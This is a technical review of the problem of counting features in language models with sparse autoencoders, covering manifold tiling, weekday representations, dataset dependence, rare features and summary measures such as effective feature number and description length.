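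The second case is probably more realistic. A feature's intensity, such as how strongly a text is about Monday, should change the length of its vector without changing the direction. Chris Olah makes this scaling part of the definition of a linear representation in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Engels and colleagues observed it in GPT-2, where the radius of each circle varies with intensity, making it look more like a cone. Michaud and colleagues consider the early plateau perhaps their most important observation and the strongest argument that manifolds do not ruin real SAEs.

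This appears to conflict with Dalili and Mahdavi's proof that tiling lowers an SAE's loss. They prove it for points at a fixed distance from the centre, but varying the distance wouldn't change much by itself. A point twice as far out needs the same directions in roughly double the amounts, so finer tiles still lower the loss. More importantly, their proof assumes that every input gets its ideal activations, whereas a trained SAE has to compute its activations with a simple encoder.

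A ReLU latent fires when the activation vector extends past some threshold along the latent's encoder direction. Suppose the threshold is 0.95. On a circle of radius 1, the latent fires within about 18 degrees of its direction, so it works as a tile. At radius 2, it fires within about 62 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it never fires. No threshold above zero selects the same range of angles at every radius. A threshold of zero does, but that range is half the circle. Four latents with thresholds of zero, one in each direction along the two axes, can reconstruct every point exactly at every radius, and the plateau occurs at four latents.

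Both results can be right, because the loss favours tiling but a ReLU encoder can't tile well when intensity varies. The same reasoning applies to JumpReLU SAEs, which also compare a distance with a threshold. Michaud and colleagues found the same plateau for JumpReLU SAEs.

This would not apply to TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations on each input. If one latent is active at a time, a TopK SAE can pick the latent whose direction is closest to the input, regardless of intensity. We therefore expect TopK SAEs to keep tiling when ReLU SAEs stop. Michaud and colleagues didn't test TopK SAEs on these spheres, so this is a guess. It fits what Bhalla and colleagues saw around the weekday circle in Llama, where TopK SAEs divided the space by angle and ReLU SAEs divided it along straight boundaries. If the guess is right, the number of latents on a manifold depends on the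 type of SAE as well as on the manifold.

Dalili and Mahdavi's own experiments are inconclusive. They trained SAEs with 256 latents on a slightly noisy circle, sphere and helix, and all five standard types spread each shape over tens to hundreds of latents. But the distance from the centre is nearly constant on a circle or sphere, so the difficulty described above doesn't arise for the ReLU encoder on those shapes.

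### Looking for tiles in real models

Michaud and colleagues looked for signs of tiling in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google trained on its Gemma 2 models. If thousands of latents tile a curve, most of them should have a neighbour that points in almost the same direction. In SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, nearest neighbours were more similar than expected by chance, but few were extremely similar. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues examined these latents in one SAE and found that every such neighbour was dead, so the pairs were not tiling a curve.

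This is decent evidence that latents don't densely tile circles and other features with few dimensions. Thirty-two latents spaced evenly around a circle would each have a neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.98. But a feature with more dimensions can hold many more latents that aren't near-duplicates. On a sphere in eight dimensions, more than 100,000 latents fit without any two having a similarity above 0.97, so a search for near-duplicates could miss them all.

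The attempt to estimate α is even less conclusive. Michaud and colleagues infer an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 from two Gemma Scope SAEs, in which the firing frequency of latents fell with rank at slopes of −0.74 and −0.57. But the slope in their model is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative, which the model doesn't allow. They also warn that the frequencies of latents may differ from those of features, since tiling would distort the latent frequencies. They leave open whether real SAEs are in the harmful regime.

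Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and tested how well the latents could rebuild known manifolds. For each manifold, they chose latents one by one and recorded how much of its variance the chosen latents explained. The explained variance levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the manifold's dimension. They call this dilution, meaning that many partly redundant latents share a manifold and no small group is enough to rebuild it. Dilution differs from the two simpler cases, in which an SAE either uses a few latents for the whole manifold or gives each small region its own latent.

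Many SAEs had latents for the last digit of the year, which fire on every tenth year, alongside latents for the decade. Twenty latents, one for each digit and one for each decade, could identify every year in a century, while giving each year its own latent would take 100. This is the same choice as between "blue" plus "square" and "blue square", but applied to positions along a single curve.

### Counting manifolds instead of directions

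A natural reply is to count manifolds instead of directions. A circle is one manifold, so the count would stay the same no matter how many SAE latents tile it. Researchers have tried to find whole manifolds by training SAEs whose units are subspaces, by grouping the latents of ordinary SAEs, and by testing whether a candidate feature can be split into parts.

Dalili and Mahdavi take the first approach. Their subspace SAE arranges its latents in groups. On each input it keeps the few groups with the strongest total response, without separately penalizing each active latent within them. It does penalize groups for using more dimensions than they need. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution for a single feature considered alone puts the whole feature in one group, provided that only one group may be active, the groups are large enough and the penalty isn't too strong. In a comparison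 on GPT-2 with equal training data, the method also reduced the mean rate of feature absorption to 4.6%, from 11.4% for the best ordinary SAE.

The proof gives no reason for an SAE to keep two features in separate groups. Suppose each group has four dimensions and the network has two circular features that often occur together. One group can hold both circles, so the SAE needs one active group instead of two. If the two features never occur together, sharing a group still frees another group for something else. The incentives that produced "blue square" latents therefore apply to groups too. The researcher also has to choose the size of a group as well as the number of groups.

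The results on GPT-2 may include an example. In the clusters that Engels and colleagues found, 9 latents represent days, 16 represent months and 10 represent years. Dalili and Mahdavi's SAE has a single group of six directions that responds to all of these and to seasons. The same part of the model can thus be counted as 35 latents, three manifolds or one subspace. Dalili and Mahdavi describe their group as bringing together what ordinary SAEs fragment, which is fair for the latents. But days and months are different concepts with different cycles, so it's less clear that one group is a better count than three clusters.

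Even the number of dimensions is uncertain. In GPT-2's raw activations, explaining 90% of the variance for these concepts of time takes 14 dimensions, more than a group of six directions can span. Olah's note for Anthropic suggests that because neighbouring points on a smooth curve are nearly parallel, a network that has to tell them apart may bend the curve through extra dimensions. What looks like noise around a circle could therefore be part of the feature. If so, counting two latents per dimension doesn't give a definite number either.

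Bhalla and colleagues group the latents of an ordinary SAE by when they fire. Let sᵢ be +1 if latent i is active on an input and −1 if it isn't. They fit a model from physics, the Ising model, in which the probability of a pattern of activity is proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

with the first sum over pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other latents. Latents that jointly span a manifold should fire together, while tiles should exclude one another, so strong links of either sign can mark a group.

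In a test on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature, these links separated the three manifolds clearly, whereas the similarity of the latents' directions, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not. On a larger scale, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call such grouping unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one thing. A strong negative link is also not enough to count two latents as one continuous feature, because latents for separate features that never occur together, such as different breeds of dog, exclude one another too.

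### When a feature has parts

Engels and colleagues give the most explicit rule for deciding whether something is one feature. They call a multidimensional feature reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they divide into two parts that either vary independently or are never active at the same time. Their examples are latitude and longitude for the first case and dog breeds for the second. A feature that we can't divide in either way is irreducible and counts as one.

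A circle passes this test. Its two coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because when the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical one must be 0. Rotating the axes doesn't make them independent, since the circle is the same after any rotation. The circle also doesn't consist of two parts that are active at different times.

The rule doesn't always match ordinary ideas of what counts as a separate property. On the bowl of colours, hue and lightness could vary quite independently, but because the bowl's radius changes with lightness, no rotation can put them in separate sets of coordinates. The rule would therefore count them as one feature. Latitude and longitude might also fail to be independent in real text, which mentions some parts of the map much more than others.

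Real activations never satisfy the definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores. The first is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other under any rotation. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band, which is high if part of the feature is often close to zero. They scored 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 latents on both and ranked them by a combination of the two. The three circular clusters came 9th, 15th and 28th. When the scores were combined differently, they came 8th, 12th and 105th. Counting irreducible features would require choosing a cut-off in this ranking, and Engels and colleagues describe the scores as measuring a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility. They were also unsure why they found so few interpretable multi-dimensional features.

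### Whether the days of the week are one feature or seven

Under this rule, the weekday circle and a continuous circle each count as one feature, although there are only seven days. Their scores are similar. With the band width that Engels and colleagues used, the largest share of points in a band is about 0.22 for a continuous circle of fixed radius and 0.29 for seven equally common points spaced evenly around it. If the seven points instead lay on seven perpendicular directions, they would count as seven features, because no two would ever be active together. The network could distinguish the seven days in either arrangement.

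Olah proposes continuity as a better sign. Any point on a circular feature defines a direction with a fixed meaning, so one could describe the circle as infinitely many one-dimensional features, but none of them is special. He suggests that if "midnight on Tuesday" lay between Tuesday and Wednesday, it would be more natural to speak of one continuous feature. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where adding "very early" or "very late" moved a day's representation toward the previous or next day, respectively.

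Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this more thoroughly, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the circle behaves more like seven separate states. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days, then moved the activations in an early layer around it at a constant speed. Activations in later layers changed little near each day and quickly in between. This suggests that the positions between days are boundaries between states and not meaningful times.

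Times of day shifted the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Gupta and colleagues then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore does represent the time of day, but mostly in directions off the circle.

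On sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed near one of the two days and moved toward the centre of the circle. This suggests that positions between days don't express uncertainty about which day it is. In ordinary web text, the days formed seven distinct clusters once Gupta and colleagues removed the shift that each context gives to all seven days equally.

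The evidence from web text and times of day seems stronger than that from steering. Gupta and colleagues note that the link between low sensitivity and naturally occurring activations is not fully understood, and that a smooth curve fitted through seven points may miss where the network would represent intermediate values. They also found that steering close to the output produces smooth changes even when steering in an early layer produces steps. Smooth changes under steering, such as those Bhalla and colleagues report, are therefore weaker evidence of a continuous feature than they seem.

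Discrete and continuous features can lead to different counts, even though computers store numbers with limited precision, which strictly makes any continuous feature a very long list of similar discrete ones. For the case where only one latent may be active, the table compares a continuous circle with a circle of 365 evenly spaced points, such as the days of a year.

| Worst error allowed | Latents for 365 points | Latents for a continuous circle |
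|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 183 | 315 |
| 0.001 | 365 | 3,142 |

When the allowed error is large, the count is practically the same for 365 points on a circle as for a continuous circle. As the allowed error shrinks, the count for the points stops at 365, while the count for the continuous circle keeps growing. With only seven points, the count stops at seven even when the allowed error is fairly large. So if Gupta and colleagues are right about the days of the week, the standard example of a continuous feature has a fairly stable count of seven with one active latent. The remaining scatter within each day would still add to the count at very small errors, unless it belongs to other features.

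The days of the week were likely to look discrete because people rarely write about anything between Monday and Tuesday. Colour varies continuously, but Gupta and colleagues leave it to future work. If intermediate shades have their own positions on the bowl and later layers respond to them gradually, the number of directions for colour will be well defined only at fixed settings.

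## How the count depends on the data

Data affect the count in two ways. First, the text used to train a network shapes what it represents, so different training text might have produced a network with a different number of features. This doesn't make the count ill defined, just as London's population is well defined even though it would have been different if history had gone another way. Second, researchers look for features by running text through the trained network and analysing the resulting activation vectors. The choice of this text is a bigger problem because it doesn't change the network, so if the count depends on it, the count isn't a property of the network alone.

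### What a dataset can hide

Suppose a layer has three dimensions, and the network represents "French", "question" and "recipe" by three perpendicular directions, always at strength 1. One dataset contains only French questions and English recipes. Their activation vectors are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which can be reconstructed from two directions, (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A second dataset also contains French statements, (1, 0, 0), and English questions, (0, 1, 0), so reconstruction requires three directions. Counting the directions needed for reconstruction therefore gives two features on the first dataset and three on the second, although the network is the same.

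The data has rank two in the first case and three in the second, so the counts differ even without a sparsity penalty. A wider dictionary wouldn't separate "French" from "question" in the first dataset, because reconstruction can't distinguish features that always occur together in the same proportion. If their strengths varied independently, the vectors would spread over a plane and the pair would need two directions again.

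A search also misses features that never occur in the sample. Without the recipes, the first dataset would contain only the vector (1, 1, 0), and one direction would be enough. An SAE wouldn't need any, because it could use this vector as its decoder constant and leave every latent off. So a search can also miss a feature that is active on every input.

Whether a rare feature occurs in a sample is partly luck. If a feature fires on each token independently with probability p, the chance that it never fires in T tokens is (1 − p)ᵀ, or about e^(−pT). Templeton and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens to identify dead latents. In a sample of that size, a latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of never firing, and one that fires once in a billion has a 99% chance. Text about one subject tends to be concentrated in a few documents, which makes it even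 more likely that a sample contains none of it. Some of the latents counted as dead in that study may just have been rare.

### One network, two collections of text

In the interim report *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot model, and changed only the training text. One SAE learned from the Pile, a large general collection of text, and the other from conversations with chatbots. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens. The table gives the variance each SAE explained, with its L0 in brackets.

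| SAE's training text | Tested on conversations | Tested on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81% (57) | 74% (71) |
| The Pile | 75% (75) | 81% (63) |

Each SAE did worse on the other's text, even though more of its latents were active there. A dictionary that matched the better SAE on each kind of text would presumably need more latents than either SAE has.

The gap was much larger for one direction, the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Earlier work had linked this direction to the model's refusals. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to approximate the direction better than a single latent from the conversation SAE did. Someone counting the features behind refusal could therefore find one or dozens, depending on the text used to train the SAE. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are so rare in the Pile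 that a latent for them would do little to improve an SAE of this width.

They also trained SAEs on the model before its chat training. An SAE trained on this earlier model with conversation text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. In this case, the text used to train the SAE mattered more than a real change in the network. The evidence comes from a single small model, with one SAE for each combination of model version and text. SAEs also vary with the random seed, so some of the difference could be chance, though chance is unlikely to explain why each SAE did better on its own text.

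SAEs trained on narrow subjects show a similar effect. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained only on medical text had latents for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis, and reconstructed the activations better than SAEs trained on broad text. *Decoding Dark Matter* also reports that specialised SAEs capture rare concepts in their subject that general SAEs miss. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) calls this failure of general SAEs "feature blindness", because the language model may well have learned the concepts that the SAE misses.

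A narrow dataset may also produce latents that add little. One commenter on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* guessed that an SAE with few concepts to learn would use its spare latents for niche combinations, which would increase feature splitting. The additional medical latents could therefore include both real discoveries and finer divisions of concepts that a general SAE already had.

Even with a single collection of text, the choice of activation vectors affects what an SAE learns. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples of the same size that favoured vectors far from those already chosen. SAEs trained on the spread-out samples had latents that were easier to explain in 79% of comparisons, but these SAEs generally reconstructed the activations less well. The spread-out samples contained more unusually long vectors, so the two sets of SAEs learned from different populations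 of vectors.

### How common a concept must be to get a latent

Templeton and colleagues measured how a concept's frequency affects its chance of having a latent in the three SAEs they trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), favouring names with few other meanings. To estimate each concept's frequency, they searched for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

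The chance that a concept had a latent increased with the concept's frequency, following an S-shaped curve. It passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. In the widest SAE, which had about 12 million live latents, a concept needed to occur roughly once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance of having a latent. The curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided when Templeton and colleagues rescaled frequency by the number of live latents. They infer that finding a latent specific to a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents.

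If the curve holds for other data, it explains why specialised SAEs do well. A disease mentioned once in 100 million tokens of general text might occur once in 100,000 tokens of medical text. For the same network, a general SAE would then need about 100 million live latents to have an even chance of including that disease, while a medical SAE would need only about 100,000.

Rare concepts may also lack latents because the model never learned them well. Templeton and colleagues couldn't rule this out, because they trained the SAEs on a mixture of text very similar to the model's own training data. Tests on synthetic data avoid this problem, since the features are known to be there, and they show that SAEs can miss rare features. In the version of the *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* test where every type of SAE found mainly the common features, the most common features appeared in about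 one in 16 inputs and the rarest in one in 300,000. The best type of SAE recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

Templeton and colleagues also expect that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature, the data needed to learn N features will grow in proportion to N. Stopping training early would then give a low count, even with a perfect training method and a dictionary of unlimited width.

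### Features too rare to find

In another 2024 note for Anthropic, Chris Olah suggests that most features may be too rare for present methods to find. By his count, the widest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet found 13 million features, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude has also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah estimates that there are at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, and therefore at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found, which would be at least 1.3 billion.

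The model might also have features for individual passages it has memorised, which would be numerous and almost never active. Olah compares these unseen features to dark matter, and dictionary learning to a telescope that at first showed only the brightest stars and shows fainter ones as it improves. He thinks features below some frequency may be effectively impossible to find without methods that are orders of magnitude more efficient. *Domain-specific SAEs* quotes an estimate from Anthropic that finding all the features would take much more computing power than training the model.

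Like the London boroughs test, the argument assumes that a model has a separate feature for each thing it knows about, instead of combining broader ones. The model could also store a fact about a coffee shop in its weights, with nothing specific to that fact in the activations until someone asks about it. Generalising from neighbourhoods in one city to all features is also a large step. I think the note makes a good case that a list of 13 million features is incomplete, but its estimate that there are a hundred times as many is little more than a guess.

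### Latents in networks that have learned nothing

If SAEs found clear latents only in trained networks, we could be more confident that a count describes what a network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on versions with random weights. Some versions had every weight replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, some kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the model's input) and randomized the rest, and some were the models before any training.

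To score a latent, Heap and colleagues had a language model write an explanation from texts on which the latent fired. They then showed the language model texts with some tokens marked and asked it to use the explanation to identify the texts that were marked correctly. Latents from the random networks often scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially for the larger models. As a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell close to chance. High scores therefore depended much more on each token having a consistent vector than on training.

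A layer with random weights can preserve structure that is already in its input. Suppose the input vector is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of a few active properties of the text and D holds their directions. A layer that multiplies x by random weights W produces Wx = (WD)z. The directions change from D to WD, but the same properties are active at the same strengths. An untrained network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could therefore yield up to 50,000 clear latents, one per token. Real layers do more than multiply, but in Heap and colleagues' small experiments, random networks with a ReLU seemed to preserve this kind of structure and sometimes to increase it.

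A count of interpretable latents may partly reflect the text. Subtracting a randomly initialized network's count from a trained network's wouldn't isolate what the trained network has learned, because it may also use the token features found in the random one.

One reply is that the random networks do represent these properties. If a feature is any property that can be read from the activations, a random network has features, and the SAE correctly identifies them. But this definition makes the count much less interesting, since nearly any network that keeps its inputs distinct would have a great many features.

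Heap and colleagues also found a difference between trained and random networks that did not show up in the scores. They used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight has an entropy of three bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if the latents there represent more abstract properties. In random networks, latents in later layers still mostly fired on one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that good average scores can't show whether SAEs find more in trained networks. In their smaller models, the scores were better for the trained networks, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in one-layer models.

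A more demanding test is whether a latent affects what the network does. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short text in which John asks to be alone, ending with "John feels". They switched off each active latent in turn and measured the change in the model's preference for "sad" over "happy". The two latents with the largest effects represented wanting to be alone and sadness, while some of the most strongly active latents had much smaller effects. A random network predicts badly whichever latents are active, so its latents have no comparable role.

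Interventions can even separate features that always occur together in the data. In the three-dimensional example, we could add "French" without "question" to an activation vector and see whether the output changes accordingly. But we would first have to think to try that direction, and the resulting vector might be one that no text produces.

Doing well on such tests also doesn't prove that an SAE has found the right units. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions or encoder weights stay at or near their random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained SAEs 0.72 on a test of whether editing latents changes one attribute of the output without changing others. Researchers also have to measure effects on the output over some set of inputs, so a count based on them needs a dataset too.

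### Whether a total needs a reference distribution

Theoretical work on SAEs usually defines its terms relative to a data distribution. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE nearly identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data from the same distribution produce almost the same dictionary and activations, apart from order and sign. To prove that SAEs converge, Ghosh and colleagues likewise assume that both training runs use the same population of inputs with the same weighting. Neither result gives any reason to expect SAEs trained on different distributions to agree.

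How we measure error determines whether counting features requires a distribution, meaning how often each input occurs. Suppose the average squared error may be at most 0.1, and a feature of strength 1, perpendicular to all the others, occurs on 20% of inputs. Omitting it adds 0.2 to the error, so it needs a latent. If we add three times as much text in which the feature never occurs, its frequency falls to 5%. Omitting it then adds only 0.05, so the count can fall by one even though the network hasn't changed.

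If the error limit applies to every input separately, adding inputs can only raise the count or leave it unchanged, and how often each input occurs doesn't matter. So we can define a total number of features without specifying a distribution over inputs, but we still have to say which inputs are included.

The network's own training data are probably the least arbitrary choice, because the network learned its features from them. But developers often keep these data secret, and people use the finished model on other kinds of text. Someone who wants to rule out dangerous behaviour also needs to know about features that become active only on unusual inputs, which the training data may not contain.

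Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, train sparse autoencoders on text that the model generates from an empty prompt, which removes the need for an outside dataset. On Pythia 2.8B, 29% of latents recurred across two random seeds with the model's own text, compared with 13% to 22% with three instruction datasets. But on five other models, the model's own text never gave more agreement than the Pile. The model's own text could also lack features for the many things it understands but would almost never write unprompted.

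Counting features over "all possible inputs" still requires choosing how to weight those inputs. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of 100 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs, and nearly all of them are meaningless strings of tokens. If each input is equally likely, real sentences are too rare to affect an average, so the count would describe the network's response to gibberish.

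Using the set of all possible inputs works better if the error must stay under a limit on every one. A smallest number of units then exists, and features that happened to occur together in one collection of text can occur separately. But nobody could check that many inputs, and the dictionary would also have to reconstruct the activation vectors that gibberish produces. Cho and colleagues treat latents that fire on more than 10% of random token sequences as "fake features". Anyone who agrees that such responses shouldn't count has to exclude some possible inputs, and deciding which ones is again a choice about the data.

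## Measures that replace a list of features with a single number

Counting latents gives a latent that fires once in a billion tokens the same weight as one that fires in every sentence. It also requires deciding whether each doubtful split counts as one feature or several. Several proposals avoid these decisions by computing a single number from the activations or the weights. Some of these numbers are more stable than a count of latents, but each depends on its own convention, and most measure something other than the number of features.

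### The effective number of features

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* starts from the way an SAE's total activation divides among its latents. Let pᵢ be the share of latent i, meaning the sum of its activations over a sample of inputs divided by the sum for all latents. The effective number of features is

F = exp(H), where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

H is the Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the total activation is spread across the latents. If n latents have equal shares, F is exactly n, and if one latent has nearly all the activation, F is close to 1. Ecologists use the same formula to calculate an effective number of species.

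Two latents with shares of 0.5 give F = 2. If a wider SAE splits one of them into two latents with shares of 0.25, the entropy rises to 1.5 × ln 2 and F rises to about 2.83. In general, splitting a latent with share p into equal halves multiplies F by 2ᵖ. If every latent splits in half, F doubles, as a plain count would, so the formula does not prevent feature splitting from inflating the number.

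F discounts rare latents. Suppose 1,000 common latents share 99.9% of the activation equally, and a million rare latents equally share the remaining 0.1%. The plain count is 1,001,000, but F is only about 1,015. This makes F more stable than the plain count, because the rare latents vary most with width, data and random seed. But anyone who wants to show that a list of features is complete needs to know about the rare latents too.

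How heavily to discount is also a choice. F belongs to a family of measures called Hill numbers,

(p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1 − q)),

where a larger q gives less weight to small shares. For shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, q = 0 gives 3, the plain count. As q approaches 1 the formula approaches F, which is 2.83, and q = 2 gives 2.67. The sparsity penalty matters too. In an SAE with perpendicular directions of length one, the penalty lowers each active latent's best activation by λ/2. If two features always have strengths 1 and 0.2, a λ of 0.2 turns these into activations of 0.9 and 0.1, and F falls from 1.57 to 1.38.

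F can be smaller than the number of neurons needed to hold the latents without interference, although the paper interprets it as the minimum. For example, two latents with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 have an F of 1.38, but storing both without interference takes two neurons if their strengths vary independently. F can also be high for a network that has learned nothing, since SAEs find many latents in networks with random weights.

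The paper tests the measure on 100 toy models, each of which compresses 20 features into five neurons. It computes F from each model's activations using an SAE with 40 latents. The results correlate at 0.94 with values computed directly from the models' weights. This is good evidence that F rises and falls with superposition, but weaker evidence that F is the right number, because a measure that was always double the true value would also correlate perfectly with it.

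Small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences provide a better test of the absolute number. F settled at 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting, whether the transformers were compiled from a written program or trained. Compressing the models into fewer dimensions had little effect on performance until the number of dimensions reached F, below which performance declined and then collapsed. So F did predict how many dimensions these networks needed, though only on tasks where superposition seemed to be absent.

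Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced F by up to half. In a network learning modular arithmetic, F fell sharply when the network stopped memorising examples and began to generalise. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to fool it, as much as doubled F on tasks with two classes and reduced it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. The two-class result goes against the prediction by Elhage and colleagues that adversarial training would reduce superposition.

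For one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 latents fired and F was 5,600. The same paper also gives the peak for that layer as 10,000, about 20 times its number of neurons. The paper recommends using F to compare networks analysed under identical settings, not to count features literally, which seems right.

### The shortest description

Another approach is to choose the dictionary that allows the shortest description of the activations. Imagine sending a set of activation vectors to someone else by sending the dictionary once and then, for each vector, the active latents and their strengths. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the SAE that minimises the number of bits in this message, among SAEs that reconstruct the vectors within a fixed error. Leaving out the dictionary itself, the length per vector is at most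 about

L0 × (B + log₂ D),

where D is the width, log₂ D is the number of bits needed to say which latent is active, and B is the number of bits used for its strength. Widening the dictionary usually lowers L0 but makes each latent longer to name, so there can be a best width in between. This removes one of the settings on which a count depends, because the researcher no longer has to decide how many latents may be active at once.

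For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per vector. Sending the layer's 768 numbers directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. An SAE could also have a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but they seem to have multiplied by the 7 bits instead of adding them. Their formula gives about 2,006. The ordinary SAE still gives the shortest message, but by a much smaller margin, and it reconstructs only 93% of the variance, while the other two methods lose nothing.

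Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the dictionary's own length because, for a dictionary of fixed size, it becomes negligible as the data grow. But the dictionary can grow with the data. If each of 8 billion activation vectors had its own latent, naming the right one would take only 33 bits, far less than 1,405. Counting the dictionary's length, at 5,376 bits for each direction, rules out this useless solution.

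Including the bits needed to describe the dictionary makes the best number of latents depend on the amount of data. Suppose a new latent takes 5,376 bits to describe and saves 10 bits each time it fires. It has to fire 538 times to save more bits than it adds. In a sample of 10 million tokens, it would need to fire about once in 19,000 tokens, but in a sample of 8 billion, once in 15 million would be enough. The number of latents in the best dictionary therefore tends to grow as one collects more text, even if the new text is just like the old.

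The precision of the strengths can also change which dictionary is best. Suppose a second SAE for the same layer had 100,000 latents and an L0 of 60, with the same reconstruction error as the first. At 7 bits per strength, the narrower SAE has the shorter description, at 1,405 bits against 1,417. At 12 bits, the wider SAE has the shorter description, at 1,717 bits against 1,730, because sending five fewer strengths now saves more bits than the longer names add. The allowed error is a separate choice, and a stricter limit generally requires more latents, more active latents, or both.

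Description length does give a rule for when a combination of features deserves its own latent. If a latent is active with probability p, saying whether it is on takes an average of

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits under an efficient code. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. With one latent for each, the cost is 2 × h(0.1), or 0.94 bits. The alternative is three latents, for A alone, B alone, and both together. If A and B are independent, the three latents cost 0.95 bits, so the two separate latents are slightly better. If the features occur together on 8% of inputs, the three cost only 0.69 bits, and splitting is better. An ordinary sparsity penalty favours the combination in both cases.

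However, the same rule gives the wrong answer for the coloured shapes, even though colour and shape are independent there. With six latents, each active on a third of inputs, describing an input takes 6 × h(1/3), or 5.51 bits. With nine latents, one for each coloured shape, it takes 9 × h(1/9), or 4.53 bits. The rule fails because this code treats every latent as independent, although an input can't be both red and blue. A better code would name one of three colours and one of three shapes, which takes 3.17 bits, the same as naming one of nine combinations. The bits needed to describe the dictionary would then break the tie in favour of six latents. So whether the shortest description has six latents or nine depends on the choice of code.

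Ayonrinde and colleagues make a similar point about nested concepts. A code that records "bird" only when "animal" is active gives a shorter description than one with separate latents for birds and for other animals. It keeps the broad concept, but someone has to choose to structure the code this way.

One test of this approach compared SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits. The SAEs had the same reconstruction error, and each latent's activation strength was recorded with about 5 bits. The description was shortest at an intermediate width, where latents looked like pen strokes that many digits could share. Latents in wider SAEs looked like whole digits, and those in narrower ones looked like small fragments. The result is sensible, but there is no known list of features for these images, so the test can't show that the selected width was correct.

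Results are encouraging on synthetic data, where the right dictionary size is known. According to Ayonrinde and colleagues, Bricken and others at Anthropic found in 2023 that entropy showed a distinctive bounce at that size. But Anthropic also reported that year that total information did not track how interpretable a dictionary was. A short description may not be an understandable one, and neither has to match the parts that the network uses.

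### Shares of a dimension

When the directions are known, as in a toy model, one can ask how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. The measure is called capacity. For feature i with direction wᵢ, which need not have length one,

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / [(wᵢ · w₁)² + (wᵢ · w₂)² + …],

where the sum in the denominator includes feature i itself. Cᵢ is 1 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and shrinks as others overlap it. Shi and colleagues point out that this is the same quantity that Elhage and colleagues call a feature's dimensionality. It helps to describe what training does. In one simple model that Shi and colleagues review, the most important features get a whole dimension, the least important get none, and those in between may share.

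The table shows the capacities for features whose directions are evenly spread in a plane.

| Arrangement | Features | Capacity of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular directions | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Two opposed pairs | 4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| 100 directions around a circle | 100 | 1/50 | 2 |

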